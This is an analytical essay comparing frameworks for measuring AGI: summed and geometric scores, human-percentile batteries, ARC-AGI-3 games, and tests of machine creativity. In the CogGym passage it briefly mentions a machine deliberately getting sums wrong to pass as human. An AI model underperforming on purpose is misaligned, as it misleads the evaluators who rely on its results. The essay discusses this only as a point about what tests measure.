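Adding the scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no memory or no reasoning could then appear general. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is much less forgiving. With each ability expressed as a percentage, GPT-5 gets

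(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-5's ten scores have an ordinary mean of 57% but a geometric mean of 0%. Almost all of the difference comes from the zero for storage. Without it, the other nine scores have an ordinary mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%. If GPT-5 had scored one point out of ten for storage, its ordinary mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

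Fourati starts from a slightly higher total of 58% and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. That mean is above zero only because the calculation replaces each zero score with one part in a million. Replacing each zero with 1% instead would give 39%. Neither replacement value comes from measuring memory, so a geometric mean is hard to interpret for any system that scores zero in a category.

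Fourati's preferred score averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to some that are lowered even more by low scores than the geometric mean is. On this score, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. Fourati notes that 24% is close to the results for versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which were about 10% and 18%. This comparison is weak support for the score, because the percentages measure different things and the 24% also depends on the number that replaces zero.

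Strict averaging can also mislead within a single ability. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% under a weighted geometric mean, because it scored zero for adaptation. Graders test adaptation with a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the rule from feedback. That test is worth one point out of ten, and GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, so 19% seems too low.

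The right way to combine test scores depends on how a job combines the abilities tested. Adding the scores suits a collection of separate tasks. A translator with a poor ear for music, for example, can still translate well. If the work needs every ability at once, a method that penalises zeros is more suitable. A personal assistant who forgets every conversation overnight will fail at most of the job, however good she is at mathematics.

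Hendrycks and colleagues seem to favour the second picture in their discussion, where they compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part. That comparison fits badly with a total that simply adds up the scores. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by a zero for storage, and they recommend publishing the cognitive profile (the score for each ability) alongside the total.

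### Comparing a machine with a sample of people

The 57% also doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with any actual group of people, because a score of 100% stands for an imaginary adult who has mastered everything in the tests. Many graduates would score below that. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tests to people and machines. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, including Legg, who has moved from a measure that needs no human test-takers to one that depends on them.

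Their framework starts with eight basic faculties:

- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses, or from text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech and actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
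- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The list overlaps with Hendrycks and colleagues' but groups some abilities differently. For instance, it puts planning under executive functions instead of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately. They don't list creativity as a separate faculty either.

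Burnell and colleagues set several conditions for the tests. Each task should isolate a particular ability as far as possible, and each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those. The AI's developers must not have access to the questions, or a model might learn the answers in training. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.

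Next, testers give the tasks to a large sample of adults who represent the wider population but have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The requirement is a compromise. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but many real jobs use knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling. People and machines get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. A system's result for each faculty is then a percentile:

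percentile = 100 × (people the system outperforms) / (people in the sample)

A system that scores higher than 620 out of 1,000 people on attention tasks is at the 62nd percentile. A score of 6 out of 10 has no clear meaning until someone decides what an educated adult should manage, but a percentile doesn't need that standard. It does depend on the sample, so the same system would rank lower among physicists than among the general public.

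Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole AI system as people use it, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and may not be able to separate them easily. But if a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory. Letting the human participants search too, as the requirement for equal tools demands, makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues leave testers to decide how to handle this in each test.

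### What the three example profiles mean

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results. In the first, a system scores below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties, and they expect it to struggle with some real tasks. In the second, it scores above the median in all ten and should do well in many real settings. In the third, it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the battery covers. Their illustration of the third result uses a stricter standard, in which the system beats the best person in the sample at every faculty. They prefer the 99th percentile in practice because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

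Few people would have the second profile, because it requires scoring above the sample's median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the proportion would be (1/2)^10, or about one person in a thousand. Abilities tend to be correlated in people, which raises the proportion. It would be one in eleven if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution. Most adults would therefore have the first profile, which Burnell and colleagues associate with "significant cognitive weaknesses". The size of a gap matters as well as its existence, because a system just below the median in one faculty may do no worse than the average person, while one at the 2nd percentile would have a real problem.

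The framework has no overall score because it is meant to reveal uneven abilities, which a total would hide. Burnell and colleagues expect a serious weakness in any one faculty to stop a system from doing some things most people can do. A system at the 95th percentile in nine faculties and the 5th in memory would have the same average, 86, as a system at the 86th percentile in all ten, but the two would suit very different jobs.

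Even without a total score, somebody still has to combine several tests of an ability, such as memory, into one score. Burnell and colleagues mention simple averages and item-response models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They also want every profile to show its uncertainty. Sources of uncertainty include the choice of test-takers and tasks, possible variation in a model's answers to the same question, and construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is named after.

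### Results for real models

The three example profiles belong to invented systems, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a full ten-faculty profile of any real model since. The tests needed to produce one did not exist in March 2026. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest, with $200,000 in prizes, for outside researchers to design them. The contest covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

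One of the winning entries, on executive functions, consists of short games in which the rules or the goal may change partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-designer zxsimon, describes a game about gathering resources and building farms. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. In another set of games, players had to work out which creatures beat which. These games were surprisingly hard for some leading models but trivial for all five people who tried them. Five testers are too few to calculate a percentile, though they are enough to show that a game is playable.

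*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers the same five faculties and adds a sixth task, which came out of the contest. For each question, a model chooses whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct direct answer earns full credit, a correct answer after a hint earns half, declining earns a quarter, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model with less than a 25% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by declining than by answering directly. This tests whether a model acts on its own uncertainty, which is harder to fake than a statement of confidence.

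*AwarenessBench* (2026) compared recent models with people on some cognitive abilities. Even the weakest human group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and by 50.6% on self-awareness, but the median model beat the best human group by 26.9% on social awareness and by 8.7% on situational awareness. Scores varied much more between models than between people, so the median model's strengths and weaknesses may not match those of any particular model.

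Some comparisons also test whether AI responds the way people do. *CogGym* (2026) uses experiments from cognitive science to compare patterns of response, including people's systematic biases, as well as right answers. A model could do well at this by making the same mistakes as people, just as the machine in Turing's imitation game might get sums wrong on purpose. Responding like a person is not the same as ability, though it is useful for simulating customers.

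The closest thing to a percentile profile comes from a standard intelligence test. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, on which the average person scores 100. Clinical psychologists marked the answers against human norms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension (99.9th percentile) but only 81 for perceptual reasoning (10th percentile). Every other model was below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning, although several reached the maximum of 150 for working memory. An average score would have hidden these differences. The researchers could not score processing speed because they left out the tasks that require a hand and a pencil.

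These models date from 2024, and parts of the test would probably be too easy for newer ones. People have to repeat at most nine digits, for instance, which is easy for a language model. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built a harder battery, with sequences of up to 1,600 items, and ran it on models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering a question correctly were more than 50 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the older model got a question right half the time, the newer one would get it right about 98% of the time.

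The Gemini models progressed unevenly even when the underlying problem was the same. One test described balanced scales in words and asked which combination of shapes would balance the last one, while another presented the same algebra in pictures. The models approached mastery of the version in words much sooner. They improved more slowly at noticing what was missing from an image than at either version of the scales problem. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues scaled the new battery against other models, which gave them room to measure improvement but means the results cannot show where Gemini 3.1 Pro stands among people.

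DeepMind's newest test uses easy questions instead. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company released it on 24 November 2026 with 544 prompts, such as counting blocks or reading a sign. The prompts come in groups of four, a question and three variations, to test whether a model is right every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, managed this 92.4% of the time. The exam covers 20 narrow skills and measures reliability, so it does not supply the missing percentiles for the ten faculties.

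## What a high battery score shows about generality and agency

Researchers give AI systems tests such as card-sorting games to estimate how they would do on the far larger number of tasks that nobody has tried. This takes two inferences. The first is from a score on some questions to an ability such as memory. The second is from good scores on ten abilities to competence at most of what people can do with their minds. Both inferences are fairly safe for people but can fail for machines. A person who repeats nine digits must have held them in mind, and a person who does well on a few mental tests usually does well on others.

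### Leaked questions and lookalikes

To catch models that learned the answers in training, Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions or write similar new ones, and they do not accept success on one set of questions as proof that a system can do the task. Keeping the questions secret also helps, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers can still prepare a model for them. The foundation publishes the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. A model trained this way has practised on puzzles much like the secret ones, even though it has never seen the secret ones themselves.

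The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of its test, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of plain numbers and wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model had evidently learned from ARC material. Many ARC puzzles are public, however, so the example does not show how much this learning raised its score on the secret ones.

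Recognising a test does not necessarily raise a model's score on it. *CogGym* reports a check in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to name the published paper behind each of 175 experiments, and it gave the exact title for 29. The closeness of its guess to the right title did not correlate significantly with how well its answers matched people's.

### Tests that change when a machine takes them

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 standard psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and compared the results with published human data. They did not test the leading commercial systems. In the digit span task, people hear a list of digits and repeat it from memory, but the models could still see the digits in their input. The models repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed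 three-digit lists correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The models were copying and rearranging text in their input, and Hou and colleagues conclude that these scores do not measure memory capacity.

They also sorted the tasks into five groups, such as working memory and metacognition, and tried to predict a model's score on each task from its scores on the rest of the group. After they controlled for the model's general level, these groups predicted scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size. If a model's overall level is already known, a good result on one memory test may therefore do little to help predict its other memory scores. The study had only two or three tasks in each group and included no leading models, so it is not conclusive, but it gives researchers a reason to check whether human categories fit machines before they publish a cognitive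 profile with a percentile for each category.

### Strengths that stand in for weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting large amounts of text, such as a project's entire code, into its input. The model then seems to remember the project when it has only read it again. Similarly, web search can make up for unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these substitutes give a "brittle illusion" of general ability. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and do not scale to jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. Searching for published facts will not reveal a particular customer's preferences.

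However, a doctor who rereads a patient's file before each appointment is also making up for a poor memory, and her patients may never notice. A substitute creates an illusion only if it fails on tasks where the real ability would succeed. A battery can test for this by including tasks long enough that rereading becomes impractical. Substitutes are most likely to succeed on short memory tests, which are also the easiest to run.

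### The model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, and they point out that the human brain is also made up of separate parts. They admit it is odd that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran into this problem with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come without instructions. In one experiment, researchers studied three of the games and built programs to help a model play. With one of these programs, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the success evidently came from the programmers' insight into particular games. After this experiment, the foundation at first refused to use any special software for official scores.

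In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported a large gain from settings that were not specific to the games. One setting keeps the model's earlier reasoning available on later turns, and the other condenses a long history. François Chollet, who designed the test, told The Decoder, a technology news site, that such settings are fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for the test.

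The foundation now reports results both ways. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, which kept its earlier thoughts. Depending on how much reasoning it did, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with only its notes, and never below 96.7% with OpenAI's settings. Keeping its earlier thoughts raised this model's score more than additional reasoning did.

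Chollet's rule also suits cognitive batteries. A memory feature that every customer gets for every task is part of the system, so testers should leave it on. If someone built a feature after studying the test, a high score partly measures that person's ability. One model can still have two legitimate scores under this rule, so a percentage means little without a description of the setup.

### Right answers reached in different ways

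People and machines can score about equally well on a task but behave differently while doing it. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people 30 short tasks covering memory, perception, decisions and planning, and kept 97 people's results. They also ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the battery 50 times each. People and machines scored about equally well on 13 tasks. For those tasks, the researchers trained a program to tell the two apart from details of their behaviour, such as whether they repeated a choice that had been rewarded. Given one person and one machine, the program ranked the person as more likely to be human 88% of the time on average. A similar program that used only final scores did so 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

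The CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, is the easiest example of this to picture. People and machines solved it equally well but clicked on the squares in different patterns. All 150 machine runs came from three models, so the program may have learned patterns specific to those models rather than ones common to machines. Three of the four researchers work for the company Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in the result. Further training on human choices made other models behave more like people, but imitation of specific habits mostly did not carry over to new tasks.

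*CogGym* is much broader, testing 50 models on 258 experiments from 100 papers. It measures how much of the variation in people's average answers a model's answers account for. The best models reached 59% on text experiments, 58% on those with images and 43% on those with video. When the researchers compared one half of the human participants with the other half, and corrected for the smaller groups, the figures were all above 90%. They also repeated 15 experiments with 521 new people, whose answers matched the original results much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (84% against 62%), so careless copying of the experiments is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores.

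Greater ability does not explain why the models differed from people either. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, and in those people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference small enough to be chance. Many of the other questions, such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident, have no correct answer, so an unusual answer makes a model less like people but not less able. It could still become a weakness in a job such as handling complaints, which requires anticipating what other people will find unfair.

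A different process counts against general ability only if it causes a system to fail at some task. The order in which a machine clicks on squares is harmless. But a child who has only memorised the multiplication tables can answer any question in them as well as a child who can multiply, and still be unable to work out 13 times 17. How a system reaches its answers is therefore a clue to how it will do on untested tasks, but researchers still have to find the tasks on which it fails. Burnell and colleagues score only what a system accomplishes, not how it does so.

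Hou and colleagues did find failures on easy tasks. In one task, the test-taker says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Like people, the models wrongly reported a match more often for near misses than for ordinary non-matching letters, but they still did so for 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. When the models had to name a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, their accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. Such plain errors would count against a system whatever process caused them.

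### The argument that AI already has general intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that it does. Chen and colleagues start from the assumption that individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is free of errors or good at everything, and conclude that machines need not be either. They also note that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. In a summary for the University of California, Johnson describes their three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: conversation good enough to pass the Turing test, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two, and few people ever reach the third.

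According to an article discussed in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, intelligence does not require autonomy. The article acknowledges that models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. The post quotes its comparison with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately whenever anyone asks. Such an oracle, the article argues, would be intelligent even if it never started anything. Autonomy matters for moral responsibility, according to the article.

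Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that developers can train for tests and that similar behaviour can have very different causes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they have never seen, but this does not show that they can reason flexibly. They also argue that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and have solved only fairly minor open problems in mathematics. Later progress has weakened the last two claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved the longstanding cycle double cover conjecture.

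Their best evidence concerns confidence. In a study they cite, models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave firm verdicts on little evidence where people withheld judgment. Hou and colleagues similarly found that models' stated confidence was a poorer guide than people's to whether their answers were right. The models scored 0.57 and people 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 37 of the 54 models placed the same bet every time. Chen and colleagues had pointed out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. That rebuts a demand for perfection, but not the complaint that models are worse than people at knowing when to doubt themselves.

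Two other replies concern what behaviour can prove. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that there is no need to explain language models' behaviour by intelligence, because people built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. To establish general intelligence, Vannacci would require behaviour that this known mechanism cannot fully explain. No machine could meet that standard, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also does not explain how it predicts the right ones, and Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers do not understand why they succeeded.

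*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind is a matter of what a system does. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the standard counterexample: a big enough table of prepared answers could reply to any typed message as well as a person would, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks its size doesn't matter. He is right that intelligence does not consist of giving good answers. Good answers can still be evidence of intelligence, though, and no existing model is big enough to have stored an answer to everything. The example also doesn't count against general ability, in the sense of competence across many tasks, because the table would be competent.

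Competence is also hard to define. Daniel Story, another contributor to the discussion, notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that people can do, then dismiss tasks that need a body as an "anthropocentric bias". The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

Will Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, finds the oracle comparison too hasty. Conner thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. This seems a fair requirement, since forming goals is one of the things people do with their minds. But it requires only the ability, and a system could be very good at working out what to aim for and still do nothing until somebody asked. Chen and colleagues can therefore drop autonomy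 from their definition, but they need evidence that models can set goals as well as answer questions.

### Whether a full score would show agency

Burnell and colleagues include setting and keeping goals in their battery, among the executive functions. A system that did well on these tests, and on those for planning and resisting impulses, could organise its behaviour around a goal when a tester gave it one. The tests don't measure what it tends to do the rest of the time. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies, including willingness to take risks, propensities and leave them off their list of faculties, to be studied separately. Similarly, a driving test shows that a driver can keep to the speed limit, but not that she will. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not fully use their abilities, since they took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job.

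A few memory tests come closer to measuring initiative. Burnell and colleagues list prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the right moment comes. For example, a manager might tell a system on Monday to send an invoice when a delivery arrives, and the delivery arrives on Thursday. A chatbot that runs only when somebody types a message cannot pass this test unaided. A system that passed could act without a reminder, though still on the manager's instruction.

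How much agency a full score would establish depends on the definition of agency. A system with top marks for planning, memory and operating a computer would have the abilities that Bent's minimum requirements call for. But those marks would not mean it had norms of its own, as Barandiaran and colleagues require, because no task in either battery makes the result matter to the system. A low score would not rule out agency either, since a sheepdog is an agent and would do terribly on both batteries.

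### Games in which the goal is hidden

ARC-AGI-3 tests more of what agents do than a list of questions can. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win a level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. The designers made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones so that practising on the public games would help less.

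The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the system takes a, it earns

(h/a)²

up to a limit that stops one very fast level from distorting the total. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. This penalises trying everything, which can work surprisingly well. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that systematically mapped the states of each game and beat the best language models of the time.

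In March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly scores then rose. The table lists some of them alongside scores on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier test, which uses static puzzles.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
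| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 on the still puzzles and much worse on the games. Some of that gap came from settings that OpenAI later changed, but the July scores suggest that a model which can find a rule on a page may not be able to find one by experiment. The best models can now do both. GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's settings, beat the human figure on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The human figure is the median for players who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it.

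GPT-6 Astra's notes contain a compact shorthand it invented for the rules of each game, the positions of objects and the moves it planned, which suggests how it did this. These games come closer than any quiz to Kenton and colleagues' test of agency, because the same key can have a different effect in each game and the player has to adjust without being told. But ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not count success at them as proof of AGI.

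The prompt for every model includes the sentence "Your goal is to win," although *ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as partly a matter of the agent's "own intrinsic drive". The model has to discover what counts as winning, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't have to decide whether to try. The human players were also given a reason to try, since the foundation paid them $5 for each game they completed. To find out what a system would pursue by itself, researchers would have to put it in a game without telling it to win and watch what it did, if anything. They could describe the result, but they could not score it without first deciding which goals were worth choosing.

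## How creativity is defined and tested in machines

Neither of the two large cognitive batteries includes a separate score for creativity. Doubts about whether a machine can create anything are older than electronic computers. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

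Turing (1950) answered several versions of Lovelace's objection. He pointed out that she had seen no evidence that the Engine could originate anything, but that this did not show that no machine could. If any digital computer could, the Engine could have run a program that imitated it, given enough storage and speed. He answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught. He answered the claim that machines never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do.

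Turing's reply that machines surprise him is the weakest, since a machine can also surprise people by malfunctioning. He expected critics to say that the creative act takes place in the person who is surprised, and he answered that this is equally true when the surprise comes from a person or a book. That may be right, but it makes surprise poor evidence of creativity, whatever its source. His better point was that people underestimate machines because they tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Someone can know the axioms of geometry without knowing the theorems, so a machine that only works out consequences can still produce something that nobody knew.

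### New, valuable and surprising

Psychologists usually define creativity as originality combined with effectiveness. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) takes this definition from Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger. Under it, a random string of letters isn't creative because it is useless, and neither is a photocopied recipe, because it isn't original. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds that a creative idea must be surprising. Patent law similarly requires that an invention not be obvious to someone skilled in the field.

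Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new to history. A schoolgirl may discover for herself that she can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. The idea is new to her but not to history, because mathematicians have known it for centuries. It is often hard to tell whether a language model's idea is new even to the model, because the idea may have been in its training text.

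Boden's other distinction concerns how an idea relates to the ideas around it:

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist pictures the atom as a tiny solar system.
- Exploring finds something new within an existing set of rules, as when a composer writes a new fugue.
- Transforming changes the rules, so that people can think what they could not think before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

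Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that AI agents can combine and explore but not transform, because every step an agent takes is a sample from a statistical model of human language. They class even a new theoretical physics formula that GPT-5.2 derived as the extension of a pattern. The argument is less convincing for models trained by reward, and they allow that further training might push a model away from what people have written. They also concede that nobody knows how to test for transformation systematically. A tester would have to specify the larger space of ideas in advance, and coming up with that space would already be the creative step.

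### Two tests named after Lovelace

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that Turing's imitation game encourages programmers to trick the judge. They wanted a test that a system could pass only by baffling the person who built it. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out their conditions. A system passes if

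1. it produces some output;
2. it can repeat the process that led to the output, which was therefore not a hardware fluke;
3. its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The last two conditions are meant to exclude luck. *The Lovelace Test Responds* (tra38, 2015) quotes an example from the original paper. A faulty factory robot attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper, and some designers see this as the beginnings of a new kind of car. Bringsjord and colleagues think nobody would credit the robot with inventing it. If a hardware fluke caused the mistake, the robot fails the second condition. If a programmer's bug caused it, the robot might repeat the mistake, but the programmer could find the bug and explain it.

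Riedl reports the objection that no system could pass the test, because anyone able to build it could explain its output given enough time. Even a system that learns would fail, since someone could work out which data had led to the output. Developers now know how they trained a language model but cannot trace why it chose a particular line of a poem, so the result depends on what counts as an adequate explanation. If "it learned to predict text and then received rewards" is enough, every language model fails, but if the explanation has to go step by step, almost any output passes. Even a terrible poem would pass, because none of the three conditions mentions quality. The test therefore measures how well people understand a system, and better methods for examining neural networks could turn a pass into a fail without any change to the machine.

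Riedl's own version drops the requirement that the system's designers be unable to explain how it produced the work. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets constraints in ordinary language. In Riedl's example, the story must have a boy fall in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl save the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee who knows that type of work can veto any combination of type and constraints that would be unrealistic for an average person to meet. The system then produces the work, and the evaluator decides whether it is a genuine example of the type and meets every constraint. The work doesn't have to be beautiful or better than an unskilled amateur's.

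To compare systems, each evaluator sets one constraint in the first round, two in the second and so on, stopping when the system fails. The score is

Σ n_i / |H|

where n_i is the round in which the system first fails for evaluator i, and |H| is the number of evaluators. If a system first fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8 with three evaluators, it scores 6. Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but that number would be 5, since each evaluator's last round was a failure.

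The Lovelace 2.0 test can detect whether a system copes with requests that its programmers didn't foresee. In 2014, Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass it, mostly because such programs needed a description of the story's world in advance. A current chatbot can write a story with aliens and a talking cat in seconds. But the evaluator came up with that combination, and the system could pass with a story made entirely of clichés. The score also counts constraints without measuring how hard they are, a problem Riedl left to later work. No particular score marks a system as intelligent or creative.

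### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists have mostly measured creativity through divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list uses for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, for which "paperweight" is a more creative answer than "building a house". Human raters usually have to mark the answers, which makes the task slow and rather subjective.

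The Divergent Association Task is quicker. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. It represents each word as a list of numbers, v, derived from the company the word keeps in a huge collection of text, and calculates

score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(v_i, v_j)), over all 21 pairs of words

The cosine is close to 1 for words that people use in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", and much lower for "cat" and "thimble". If every pair had a cosine of 0.2, the score would be 80. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100, and people who score highly also tend to do well on other creative tasks.

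*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, used this task to compare 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The people came from five English-speaking countries, about 80% of them from the United States, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers in each of five age groups. They found the test online after reading or hearing about it, so they may have been unusually interested in creativity. Each model took the test 500 times.

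Several leading models scored higher than the average person. GPT-4 clearly did, while Gemini Pro's scores did not differ significantly from people's. No model matched the average of the most creative half of people, and the gap grew for the top quarter and again for the top tenth. Newer versions of GPT-4 did not reliably improve on the original. The three models that did best on the word task also wrote haiku and film synopses, but people's writing covered a wider range of meaning in both.

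A model can score below the average for the top half of people and still outscore most people. If scores follow a normal distribution, that average is higher than about 79% of all people's scores. At its most random setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72% of people's scores. The comparison also slightly favours people, because the researchers selected the top half by their scores on this same test but counted all of each model's attempts. Some of the people selected were lucky and would score lower a second time. But people's scores are fairly stable from one attempt to the next, so luck probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

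Other studies conflict on whether machines outscore people on average. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people when it always picked the most probable next word. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* reports that machines did no better on average than varied samples of people, and that people were ahead at the top. According to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), differences in method probably explain such contradictions. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* provides direct evidence of this from the Alternative Uses Task. Chatbots scored higher than people on average, but their lead on each participant's best idea was no longer significant once people got better instructions and more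 suitable time limits.

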